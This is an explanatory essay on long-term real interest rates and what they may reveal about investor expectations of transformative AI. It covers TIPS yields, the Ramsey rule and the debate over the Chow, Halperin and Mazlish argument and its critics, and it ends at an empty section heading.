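# Real interest rates in an AI investment boom, as a signal and as a constraint

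## What real interest rates are and where they stand

A real interest rate is the return on lending after subtracting expected inflation. Economists have long used real rates on loans of ten to thirty years to study how people divide their income between spending now and spending later. In the past few years, some have also looked to these rates for evidence about artificial intelligence. In standard theory, people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, save less today, which raises real rates. Economists might therefore be able to infer what investors believe about AI from the rates. The companies building AI also borrow so much that they may be pushing rates up, which would make each further data center more expensive. Economists dispute both claims, and much of the dispute depends on a few terms from the bond market.

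### Reading a real rate from bond prices

The interest rate on an ordinary bond is nominal, meaning that it is not adjusted for inflation. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 3% gets back $103. If prices rise by 2% in the meantime, that $103 buys roughly what $101 bought at the start, so the lender's real return is about 1%. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, a Reuters analysis, uses the same figures, subtracting expected inflation of 2% from a nominal yield of 3% to get a real yield of 1%.

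The expected inflation in that subtraction can't be observed directly, but the US Treasury sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Because these payments compensate investors for whatever inflation occurs, the yield on TIPS is already a real yield. In the example, an ordinary Treasury bond would yield 3% and TIPS of the same length would yield 1%. The 2-percentage-point gap is the break-even inflation rate, at which the two bonds pay the same. It is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect, because some investors will pay extra for protection against inflation and others will pay extra for ordinary bonds, which are easier to sell.

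Bond prices and yields move in opposite directions because the Treasury fixes a bond's payments when it issues the bond, so only the price can change afterwards. A buyer who pays $100 for a promise of $103 in a year earns 3%, while one who pays $98 for the same promise earns 5.1%. Over thirty years of payments, a small change in yield means a large change in price. Enna (2026) gives an example in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*. In February 2026 the Treasury issued a 30-year TIPS paying 2.375% a year on its inflation-adjusted principal, and investors bought it at a real yield of 2.473%, which works out to about $98 per $100 of principal. On August 20 the Treasury sold more of the same bond at a real yield of 2.973% and a price of $88.32. The rise of half a percentage point in yield had cut the price by about a tenth in six months. The February buyers will still earn 2.473%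 above inflation if they hold the bond to maturity, but anyone who had to sell in August took the loss.

TIPS yields are the best direct measure of long-term real rates, but they can also rise when investors sell TIPS to raise cash. During the financial panic in November 2008, the 10-year real yield averaged 2.89%, up from 1.85% two months earlier, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Yields rose because investors were selling TIPS and whatever else they could for cash, not because they expected a boom.

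### Expected short rates, the term premium and the natural rate

An investor with money to put away for thirty years can buy one 30-year bond, or can lend for a few months at a time and keep renewing. The long bond has to compete with the string of short loans, which suggests a way of splitting its yield:

30-year real yield = average short-term real rate expected over the thirty years + term premium

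The term premium is the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. The August price of the February TIPS shows why they might want that extra yield. The premium can be negative when investors value long bonds as insurance against bad times.

Because the first part is an average over thirty years, a change in the central bank's short-term rate has a large effect on it only if investors expect the change to last. On December 1, 2026, money markets were pricing in a total rise of 78 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the Federal Reserve's short-term rate by mid-2027, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). If inflation expectations don't change, the whole rise is real. It then adds only about 8 basis points to a 30-year average if investors think it will last three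 years and then reverse, but nearly the full 78 if they think it is permanent.

The market prices only the sum of expected short rates and the term premium. A 30-year real yield of 3.3% could consist of expected short rates averaging 2.8% and a term premium of 0.5 percentage points, or of 2.3% and 1.0. Economists use statistical models to separate the two, but their estimates differ by model. This makes it hard to infer beliefs about the distant future from a bond yield, since a higher term premium raises the yield just as higher expected rates do.

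Expectations about short rates decades ahead depend largely on beliefs about the natural rate, also called the neutral rate or r*. This is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, with full employment and stable inflation. In a Brookings podcast by Eberly, Edelberg and colleagues (2025), *Is the neutral rate of interest going to start climbing*, the economist Lukasz Rachel describes it as an anchor for the rates that central banks set. He estimates that it has fallen in the advanced economies from about 5% in the 1970s to perhaps 0.6% today.

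Economists have to infer r* because no economy has ever been free of shocks. One method uses spending and inflation, which should pick up when the central bank's rate is below r* and weaken when it is above. But oil prices, wars and elections also affect spending and inflation, and Rachel says that separating out their effects leaves wide margins of error. He instead builds a model of saving and investment, checks its predictions against things he can observe, and uses it to calculate r*. Edelberg gives an example of how a wrong estimate could mislead a central bank. If the bank thinks r* is 0.5% and sets its real rate at 1.5%, it believes it is restraining the economy, but if r* is really 3%, it is stimulating it. Questioners at the conference where Rachel presented his paper suggested that the uncertainty runs to many percentage points, so his estimate of 0.6% should be treated with caution.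 The 30-year real yield was about 2.6% when the podcast came out in December 2025, two points above Rachel's figure. Term premium, investors' expectations that r* will rise, and error in the estimate may each explain some of the gap.

### Two ways for a rate to rise

A simpler account, which Rachel also uses, starts from the saving and borrowing behind the bond market. Households save for retirement or against bad luck. Firms and governments borrow to build things or to cover deficits. The real interest rate settles where the amount people want to lend matches the amount others want to borrow.

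In a hypothetical economy, savers want to lend 100 and borrowers want to borrow 100 at a real rate of 2%. Each percentage point increase in the rate raises desired lending by 4 and reduces desired borrowing by 6. If savers become less willing to lend and offer only 90 at 2%, the shortage of 10 pushes the rate up to 3%, where lending and borrowing both equal 94. If borrowers instead become keener and want 110 at 2%, the shortage is also 10 and the rate also rises to 3%, but lending and borrowing both equal 104.

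A rate can rise from 2% to 3% because people save less or because borrowers want more, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The amount of lending helps, since it falls when people save less and grows when borrowers want more. It helps less when the new borrower is a government that borrows the same amount at any interest rate. Total lending still rises to 104 in that case, but the government takes 10 and private firms get 94, down from 100.

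Changes in both saving and borrowing have affected real interest rates. Rachel points out that the average worker in 1970 could expect about seven years of retirement, while today's can expect more than twenty. People therefore want to save more, which has held rates down. Over roughly the same period, government debt in the advanced economies rose from under 30% of GDP to about 90%, which pushed rates up. The economist Basil Halperin describes the effects of AI on both saving and borrowing in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save, and a smaller supply of savings raises interest rates. Meanwhile, companies want to borrow more for data centers. His example is a Meta bond issue that he remembers as something like $27 billion. A single piece of news about AI can change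 both saving and borrowing at once.

The real rate discussed here is the safe rate, which borrowers pay when lenders have almost no doubt of being repaid. Enna, for example, describes the return on TIPS as "near-zero-risk". A company's cost of capital is higher, because it is the return the company must offer lenders and shareholders to fund a project: the safe rate plus premiums for risk. Suppose the safe real rate is 3.3%, lenders want 1.5 points more, shareholders want 5 points more, and the company raises half its money from each. Its cost of capital, ignoring taxes, is 6.55%. The safe rate influences that figure but doesn't determine it. If the safe rate fell by a point while nervous shareholders raised their premium from 5 points to 8, the company's cost of capital would rise to 7.05%. Treasury yields are therefore only partial evidence of what it costs to build a data center.

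### US real yields since 2020

The 30-year real yield in the United States fell below zero in 2020, averaging −0.35% in August, and reached its lowest monthly average, −0.44%, in November 2021, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). An investor who bought a bond at that yield and held it to maturity accepted a small loss of purchasing power every year for three decades. The yield then rose to 2.48% by October 2023. That increase of almost three percentage points in under two years makes up more than three quarters of the whole rise from the 2021 low to December 2026. For the next two and a half years, the monthly average stayed between 1.9% and 2.75%.

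The second climb began in 2026. The 30-year real yield fell to 2.43% on February 27, its low for the first five months of the year, according to *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*. On the morning of March 31 Halperin put it at 2.75%, which he said was the highest in 20 or 25 years. The official figure was 2.69% that day and 2.78% a few days earlier. By mid-August Robertson put it at around 3%, which fits the 2.973% at the Treasury's auction on August 20. The Chinese financial news service Yicai reports in *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) that the 30-year real yield closed at 3.31% on December 3 and the 10-year at 2.93%. These market quotes agree with the Treasury's series, in which the 10-year real yield was 2.91% the day before, 1.06 percentage points higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

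| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 (monthly average) | −1.01% | −0.35% | FRED, FRED |
| November 2021 (monthly average) | −1.06% | −0.44% | FRED, FRED |
| October 2023 (monthly average) | 2.41% | 2.48% | FRED, FRED |
| September 2024 (monthly average) | 1.62% | 1.93% | FRED, FRED |
| August 2026 (10-year: monthly average; 30-year: auction) | 2.40% | 2.97% | FRED, Enna |
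| December 3, 2026 (market close) | 2.93% | 3.31% | Yicai |

Investors and economists disagree about why yields rose in 2026, but the rise was in the real part of the yield. The nominal 30-year yield also hit its low on February 27, at 4.632%, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). By December 3 it had risen 0.78 points to 5.42%, while the real yield had risen 0.88 points. The break-even inflation rate therefore slipped from about 2.2% to 2.1%, though the figures come from different data providers, so the last few basis points mean little. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, charted the 10-year yield from the same February date to late September and found that most of its rise was real too. Real yields also rose outside the United States. Robertson reported in August that British and German 10-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade.

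The 10-year and 30-year yields together also give a rough estimate of the average rate in years 11 to 30. If the rate averages 3.31% over thirty years and 2.93% over the first ten, it must average about 3.5% over the remaining twenty. That figure includes whatever term premium investors want, so it is not a forecast of short rates in the 2040s.

Long-term real yields are above their 2007 level but probably below their 2000 level. The Treasury issued no 30-year TIPS between October 2001 and February 2010, so today's 30-year yield can't be compared with that of a new 30-year bond from 2007. The 10-year yield averaged 2.78% in October 2026, above its highest monthly average in 2007, which was 2.69% in June. For the years around 2000, the most useful series is the average yield on all TIPS with more than ten years left to run. FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*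 (2026) puts it at 3.96% for 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom, 3.47% for 2001, 2.34% for 2007 and −0.31% for 2021. FRED's monthly figure for May 2026 was 2.67%. If the average has since risen as much as the 30-year yield, it is now near 3.25%, almost a percentage point above 2007 and about 0.7 points below 2000.

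## The view that low real rates mean markets do not expect transformative AI soon

A 30-year real yield of 3.3% is far below what it would be if investors were confident that AI would soon transform the economy. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish first argued from low real rates in *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 30-year real yield had ended 2022 at 1.6%. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) within a few decades, they would have little reason to save, and long-term real rates would be much higher than that. So either investors don't expect it, or they are making a mistake that will lose them a lot of money.

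In November the three economists turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). They consider two cases. In one, aligned AI, which does what people want, raises the growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual pace. In the other, unaligned AI causes human extinction. They claim that long-term real rates would rise a lot if investors expected either one.

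### The Ramsey rule

Suppose someone can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real rate r. If interest compounds continuously, lending leaves them with e^r dollars next year, which is about 1 + r when r is small. Each of those dollars is worth less to them than a dollar today. They are impatient, so enjoyment next year counts for a little less than enjoyment now. They may be dead. And if they expect to be richer by then, an extra dollar will matter less to them. They are indifferent between spending and lending when the interest exactly makes up for all of this:

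u′(C₀) = e^(r − ρ − δ) × u′(C₁)

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, u′(C) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes C, ρ is impatience, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Economists call this an Euler equation.

They usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ). The number γ measures aversion to uneven consumption, or how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer. With an aversion of 1, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar half as much. With an aversion of 2, they value it a quarter as much. If consumption grows at a rate g, then C₁ = C₀ × e^g, and an extra dollar next year has e^(−γg) times the value of one today. Substituting this into the equation gives 1 = e^(r − ρ − δ − γg), which holds only if the exponent is zero. The result is the Ramsey rule:

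r = ρ + γg + δ

real rate = impatience + (aversion × growth) + yearly extinction risk

Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and aversion at 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates in the data they collected had never gone above 5%.

Economists call the wish to spread spending over time consumption smoothing. A household that expects to be rich can borrow and spend some of the money early, but a whole economy can't, because next decade's goods don't exist yet. If everyone tries to borrow, or stops lending, the interest rate rises until people are willing to wait.

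Extinction risk also makes people less willing to lend, because nobody could spend a bond's payments after extinction. If the risk is 1% a year, buyers want one percentage point more interest. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) models a date after which money no longer matters, either because everyone is dead or because everyone is so rich that an extra dollar adds nothing. Bond prices depend on how likely that date is to come before the bond pays, not on which outcome it brings, so the prospect of either one raises rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this equivalence is still in the June 2026 version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper. Fear of a catastrophe that left people alive but poor would instead lower rates, because they would badly need safe payments.

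There is little direct evidence for the extinction term, because nobody has a reliable record of how extinction risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but not how far a risk that everyone shares would move the market rate.

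The growth term holds up in more realistic models. Chow and colleagues consider models with limits on borrowing, overlapping generations, or more complicated preferences. In nearly all of them, faster growth raises the real rate as long as it makes an extra dollar less valuable. Growth might not have that effect on the value of a dollar if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or if new goods keep giving them better things to buy. Other economists have since built models in which rapid AI growth lowers safe rates.

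Inequality also complicates the argument, because people who expect no gains from AI have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues reply that investors affect prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the expectations of a rich minority could largely determine prices. This reply is strongest if the people who will gain from AI are already large investors. Chow and colleagues also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

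The theory applies only to long-term rates. When a central bank raises the real rate, growth slows for a year or two. Over decades, prices and wages have time to adjust, and expected growth drives the real rate. Chow and colleagues therefore use rates of ten years or more in their regressions, and find that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates.

### How a probability of AI changes a bond's yield

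A rate of 31% assumes that 30% growth is certain, but investors at most consider it possible. A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment at the end of its term. If growth stays at 2%, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 3% every year, and a bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 in thirty years costs $100 × e^(−0.9), or $40.66.

Now suppose everyone knows that AI will raise growth to 30% from year 10 onward. The rate is 3% for ten years and 31% for the next twenty, an average of 21.7%. The bond costs $100 × e^(−6.5), or 15 cents. The price is so low because people will consume about 490 times as much in year 30 as they do today, so $100 will mean about as much to them as 20 cents does now. Discounting for 30 years of impatience reduces that to 15 cents.

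If the probability of the jump is 50%, the bond's price is the average of what the payment is worth today with the jump, 15 cents, and without it, $40.66. That average is $20.40, of which the AI outcome contributes less than 8 cents. The bond therefore yields 5.3%. This is well below 12.3%, the average of the yields in the two outcomes (21.7% and 3%), because the buyer averages the payment's value in each outcome and the yield follows from the resulting price.

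| Probability of the event in year 10 | Price if growth jumps to 30% | Yield if growth jumps to 30% | Yield if everyone dies instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | $36.61 | 3.35% | 3.35% |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% | no buyers |

A moderate probability of even the most extreme outcomes raises long-term yields only slightly. Almost all of the bond's price comes from the outcome in which AI doesn't arrive and money still matters. If the probability of the jump is p, the price is therefore close to (1 − p) × $40.66, and the yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/30. The formula is exact for extinction. A 20% probability lowers the price by a fifth, but spreading that loss over thirty years adds only 0.74 percentage points to the yield.

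The aversion parameter hardly changes this, because the payment is worth little in the AI outcome whichever value is used. Economists disagree about the value, and Chow and colleagues mention estimates that correspond to a range from 0.5 to 5. If it is 0.5, a 50% chance of the jump adds 2.1 points instead of 2.3.

Shorter bonds give better evidence of when investors expect the jump. If investors see a 20% chance of it in year 10, a 10-year bond still yields 3%, because it pays out before anything happens. If they see the same chance in year 5, the 10-year yield rises to 4.6%, because ten years of interest, instead of thirty, must compensate for the possible loss. The 10-year real yield was about 2.9% in early December 2026, which is stronger evidence than the 30-year yield against a widespread belief in explosive growth by the early 2030s.

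Chow and colleagues use a fuller model in which transformative AI can arrive in any year. They take the yearly chances from a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. When it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% and a 15% chance that everyone dies. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% in a world without transformative AI. Raising the chance of extinction from zero to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

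They also try other arrival dates. The formula −ln(1 − p)/30 comes close to their results once p is the chance of arrival at any time in the thirty years:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Approximate chance within thirty years | Rise in 30-year rate in their model | Rise from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
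| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3 points | 3.3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 88% | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50% within five years | 98% | 13.0 points | 13.9 points |

Their strongest conclusion, that markets are "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, is based on the last two rows. But both rows assume the same yearly chance for all thirty years, which leaves little or no chance that transformative AI never arrives. Someone who sees a 50% chance within ten years and thinks AI will otherwise stall for decades should expect a rise of about 2.3 points, not 6.5. The 30-year yield mainly reflects the chance investors give to nothing extraordinary happening in that time.

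The model also overestimates the level of rates, giving 2.8% for a world without transformative AI when the real yield at the time was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the error to the simplicity of the model, which leaves out precautionary saving (saving more because the future is uncertain), and say that what matters is the three-percentage-point difference between their two scenarios. That is reasonable for large differences. But the 1.2-point error is about as large as the effect of a 30% chance of transformative AI, so comparing the model with actual yields can't show whether investors see a chance of that size or none.

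### An efficient market or a mistaken one

Chow and colleagues offer two readings of low real rates. If the efficient market hypothesis is right, meaning that prices already reflect the available information, transformative AI is probably decades away. Alternatively, investors are badly underestimating AI, and anyone who knows better can profit.

They lean toward the first reading. Even an investor who has never thought about AI has a strong incentive to look for information that would move the price of every long-term bond. They also point to cases in which traders worked out something the public didn't know. After the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible contractor before any official finding. In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% after hydrogen bomb tests were announced,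 and correctly concluded that the bombs used lithium. In both cases, though, traders were working out the cause of something that had already happened, and somebody already knew the answer, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

Halperin also favors bond yields because the alternatives are weak. In an interview on the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, he complained that there was no long-term prediction market for advanced AI. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus average people's guesses, but the forecasters have no money at stake. The best real-money question he knew of was whether an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030, which is much narrower than a question about economic growth.

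The efficient market hypothesis is also hard to test. Checking whether a price is right requires a theory of the right price, so a failed test might mean that either the market or the theory is wrong. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which allows a third explanation of low rates besides their two. Investors might expect transformative AI and still be pricing bonds sensibly, if the Ramsey rule is a poor guide to how AI would affect rates.

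The second reading implies that someone who believes AI is close, and that other investors will come to agree, should short long-term government bonds: borrow them, sell them, and buy them back for less once yields have risen. Chow and colleagues estimate that about $1 trillion is at stake in the US Treasury market alone. A bond's duration is the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one point. Privately held Treasuries were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise would cut their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to run, which gives the $1 trillion figure. The gain per dollar is larger on longer bonds. Chow and colleagues calculate that a fund of long-term TIPS with a duration of 20 years would lose 60%. The actual loss would be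 nearer 45%, because each further rise in yield applies to a price that has already fallen.

The trade is risky even for someone who is right about AI. Yields might fall first and force the investor to close the position at a loss, or AI might kill everyone before other investors change their minds. Chow and colleagues therefore also suggest borrowing at today's low rates and spending the money now, for instance on AI safety research. In their example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at a real rate of zero would repay only $5 on average. Borrowing would be attractive at any rate below 100%. This strategy works even if the market never corrects itself. Critics reply that neither strategy gives believers enough reason to borrow or trade on a scale that would move market prices.

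Yields rose after the post appeared, so anyone who shorted long-term TIPS and held the position gained from the fall in price, before costs. That doesn't show that other investors had come to expect transformative AI. Real yields had also risen by two percentage points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

### Why bonds and not stocks

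Investors who are excited about AI usually buy shares in the companies that build it or make its chips. But in an appendix to the forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that stock prices are close to useless for judging whether markets expect transformative AI, mainly because extinction would make shares worthless. Hope of a boom and fear of catastrophe both push bond yields up. But hope may raise share prices while fear lowers them, so investors could take both possibilities very seriously without visibly moving share prices.

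Even without catastrophe, shareholders might not collect the gains. A government could nationalize a company that had developed such a powerful technology, and OpenAI at the time capped its investors' returns. The company that succeeds might also be private, and so absent from stock indexes.

Faster growth can also lower stock prices by raising interest rates. If dividends grow at a rate g forever and investors discount them at a rate r, the stock market is worth the yearly dividend divided by r − g. Leaving out extra returns for risk, r − g equals ρ + (γ − 1)g under the Ramsey rule. With an aversion of 1, growth drops out, and the market is worth 100 times its dividend whether growth is 2% or 30%. With an aversion of 2, it is worth 33 times its dividend at 2% growth but only about 3 times at 30%, because the higher discount rate outweighs the faster dividend growth. With an aversion below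 1, faster growth raises stock prices. Chow and colleagues use the inverse of aversion, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and say that growth lowers stock prices when this elasticity is above one. In fact, growth lowers them when it is below one, as in their own example, where prices fall sharply with an elasticity of 0.1.

One reader replied under the appendix that this concerns the market as a whole, and that chipmakers could still outperform other companies if investors came to expect an AI boom. Chipmakers are mostly public and hard to displace, and shares in the chip designer Nvidia had risen by about 161% in less than a year. This is a fair point about which companies would benefit, but Nvidia's shares would also rise if investors expected AI to be a large, profitable industry in an economy that kept growing at 2%. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because investors who are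 enthusiastic about AI stocks may expect profits without expecting widespread, lasting prosperity.

### Which growth rates the yields rule out

Halperin still held the core of this view in March 2026, but he claimed less for it than the original post did. In his Mercatus Center interview he called it "a simple gut check". He thought rates would certainly rise a lot if markets expected 30% growth, or even 10%, and that markets weren't predicting such growth with much confidence over the next five or ten years, or perhaps even twenty. He didn't think markets ruled out a boom like that of the late 1990s, with very fast revenue growth at AI companies. He said 5% growth would be astounding by recent standards but hard to detect in interest rates. He also thought growth could accelerate rapidly in the long run if AI came close to automating all human labor.

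The 30-year bond shows why 5% growth is hard to detect. If everyone knew that growth would rise from 2% to 5% in year 10, the yield would be 5.0%, compared with 21.7% for a jump to 30%. A 50% chance of 5% growth would give a yield of about 3.85%, and a 20% chance about 3.3%. In this model, a new belief in either a 23% chance of 30% growth from year 10 or a 50% chance of 5% growth would explain the whole 0.88-point rise in the 30-year real yield since February 2026. An increase in the term premium unrelated to AI would also explain it.

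## The view that bond prices cannot reveal beliefs about AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates that either transformative AI is far off or investors are missing a large profit. Jakob (2023) argued in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that well-informed investors may expect transformative AI soon and still not bet against bonds, because the bet wouldn't benefit them. This is an example of what economists call limits to arbitrage, where a price can stay wrong if the people who know better can't profit from correcting it.

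### Why a believer might spend instead of betting

Jakob accepts, for the sake of argument, that transformative AI means either extinction or explosive growth that everyone shares, so an extra dollar is worth little afterwards in either case. He imagines a machine that turns $1 into $100 at some unknown date and adds fair compensation for the wait. A patient investor would pay $99 for it today. But suppose the machine pays out the day after transformative AI arrives. The $100 would be worth almost nothing to its owner by then, so nobody would buy the machine the day before, or on any earlier day, except in the hope of selling it to someone more foolish.

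A believer can still save less and spend more now. If enough people did that, interest rates would rise, but Jakob estimates that it would take tens of millions of people. The world saves between a quarter and a third of its GDP each year, or very roughly $25 trillion to $33 trillion. A billionaire who spends an extra $100 million a year reduces world saving by less than a thousandth of one percent. To reduce it by 1%, ten million people would each have to spend an extra $25,000 to $33,000 a year. He therefore thinks interest rates are closer to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe than to a poll of the best-informed investors.

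### Shorting a 30-year bond

The inflation-adjusted bond from the earlier example pays $100 in thirty years and costs $40.66 at a real yield of 3%. Suppose an investor is certain that transformative AI will arrive in year 10. She borrows the bond, sells it, and leaves the $40.66 with the lender as security, along with $20 of her own. The deposit earns 3% a year, and the bond's price also climbs 3% a year as its payment gets nearer. As long as the yield stays at 3%, she breaks even before fees. Her profit depends on when other investors change their minds:

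| When other investors change their minds | Bond price before | Bond price after | Her profit | Time left to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5, when they come to see a 50% chance of AI in year 10 | $47.24 | $23.71 | $23.53 | Five years |
| Year 9, when they come to see the same chance | $53.26 | $26.73 | $26.53 | One year |
| When AI arrives and growth jumps to 30% | $54.88 | $0.20 | $54.68 | Years, but money matters less and less |
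| Never, because AI kills everyone first | $54.88 | None | None | None |

If everyone dies before the market reacts, the trade is worthless, as Jakob says. His argument is weaker if growth jumps to 30%. Bond yields would rise at once, but people would need 2.3 years to become twice as rich and 7.7 to become ten times as rich. The investor could collect her $54.68 while a dollar was still worth almost as much to her as before. The profit would be useless only if AI made everyone rich almost overnight, or if nobody honored financial contracts.

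Waiting is expensive, though. One reader of the original post looked into shorting a fund of long-term TIPS and found borrowing fees of 4% to 6.44% a year. At 4%, five years of fees would take about $9 of the $23.53 profit. She would also lose $6.50, a third of the money she put up, if the yield fell by half a point in the first year, about as much as the 30-year real yield fell between October 2023 and September 2024. An investor who expects others to catch on in year 9 may reasonably decide not to make the trade.

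### Whether other investors would notice in time

A bet on rising rates therefore depends on other people's beliefs. Jakob says it pays off only if most consumers realize AI is close, realize it early enough for the bettor to enjoy the money, and conclude that their savings will matter less. They might instead conclude that their savings will matter more if they expect to lose their jobs without sharing in the new wealth.

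Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this in the original post. They argue that anyone who refuses to bet because they fear an unaligned AI will kill everyone before the bet pays off must believe both that AI will take off extremely fast and that the forces pushing markets toward the right price are weak.

In the discussion under *AGI and the EMH*, one defender of the post found it odd that accountants could be out of work and superintelligence close while traders had noticed nothing. "Traders are not dumb," this reader wrote, or at least the few needed to move the market aren't. Critics answered that even if traders noticed a few months before the end, the profit would come too late to be much use. Another reader worried that belief might spread to the most open-minded investors and then stall for years, leaving early traders with a losing position.

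A bond differs from Jakob's machine because households that come to expect AI will want to sell bonds so they can spend the money. The short seller profits from that change in demand and doesn't need to find a fool. If beliefs change gradually over several years, she can make money well before AI arrives, and so can the traders who copy her. Low yields are therefore some evidence that few investors with much money expect others to become convinced soon, with time left to enjoy the gains. That is a narrower finding than that few informed investors expect AI.

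Investors who expect AI soon also have better bets than one against bonds. One reader told Jakob that many such investors he knew had bought AI shares for the better returns, and that some also liked cheap 30-year mortgages. They thought property rights might well survive AI, so wealth would still matter afterwards. Jakob agreed that this was more realistic than the assumptions he had granted. But the reader also thought that most of the money in the bond market belonged to people who didn't expect explosive growth. He based this on talking to investors and reading what they wrote, which is more direct evidence for Chow and colleagues' conclusion than the yields are.

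### Saving under the threat of extinction

Another objection is that people who fear extinction may not spend their savings at all. One reader compared them to a card player who assumes that the one card that can save him will come up, because otherwise nothing he does matters. In the reader's example, Alice sees a 50% chance that the world will end tomorrow. She can take $1 million today in exchange for a $1.5 million vacation home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. On paper she gains, because she gives up only $750,000 on average. But if she can't do anything worthwhile with $1 million in a day, she gains nothing if the world ends and loses $500,000 if it doesn't.

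The example gives Alice one day, but another reader worked out a case with five years. Someone plans to spend $5 million over fifty years, at $100,000 a year, and learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. If interest rates are zero and each doubling of her spending is worth the same to her, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that if she survives. Switching to this plan benefits her only as much as a 3% increase in her yearly spending would. The reader concluded that most people wouldn't bother to change their spending.

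This is a good reason to expect people to react slowly, but not to expect them to want the same savings as before. The best plan raises her spending by 82% for five years. If everyone tried this, there wouldn't be enough goods, and interest rates would have to rise a lot to persuade people to wait. How many people would act for such a small benefit is an open question.

The evidence on behavior is thin. Besides the studies of AIDS treatment and Huntington's disease, Chow and colleagues cite an experiment in Malawi that corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, after which they invested more in farming and livestock. A few papers also find that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, though Chow and colleagues think these papers have severe limitations. This evidence supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show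 how large it is in a bond market.

### A chance of stagnation

Bond yields average over everything investors think might happen, so fear of stagnation could hide hope of explosive growth. If growth stops completely in year 10, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 1% from then on, and the $100 bond is worth $60.65 instead of $40.66. Stagnation makes the bond more valuable because the payment is worth more to people who don't expect to get richer.

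However, the possibility of stagnation can hide expectations of explosive AI growth only if investors think stagnation is about twice as likely. The AI outcome removes almost all of the bond's $40.66 value, while stagnation adds only $20. To cancel a 20% chance of 30% growth, investors would have to give stagnation a 40% chance. The philosopher William MacAskill gives it a 35% chance in his book *What We Owe the Future*, which would hide a 17% chance of explosive growth. The Samotsvety forecasting group's estimate of 5% would hide only about a 2.5% chance.

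These figures set aversion to uneven consumption at 1. With an aversion of 2, a 16% chance of stagnation is enough to cancel the effect of a 20% chance of explosive growth. A collapse would have a larger effect than stagnation. If consumption shrank by 2% a year from year 10, a 16% chance of collapse would be enough even with an aversion of 1.

Chow and colleagues tested the objection in their fuller model. With Cotra's forecast and a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, which they consider unrealistically high, the 30-year rate still rises by 2.1 percentage points, compared with about 3 without stagnation. The objection therefore holds against using yields to rule out a modest chance of transformative AI, but not against using them to argue that investors aren't confident it will arrive.

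### Who is paid to study the question

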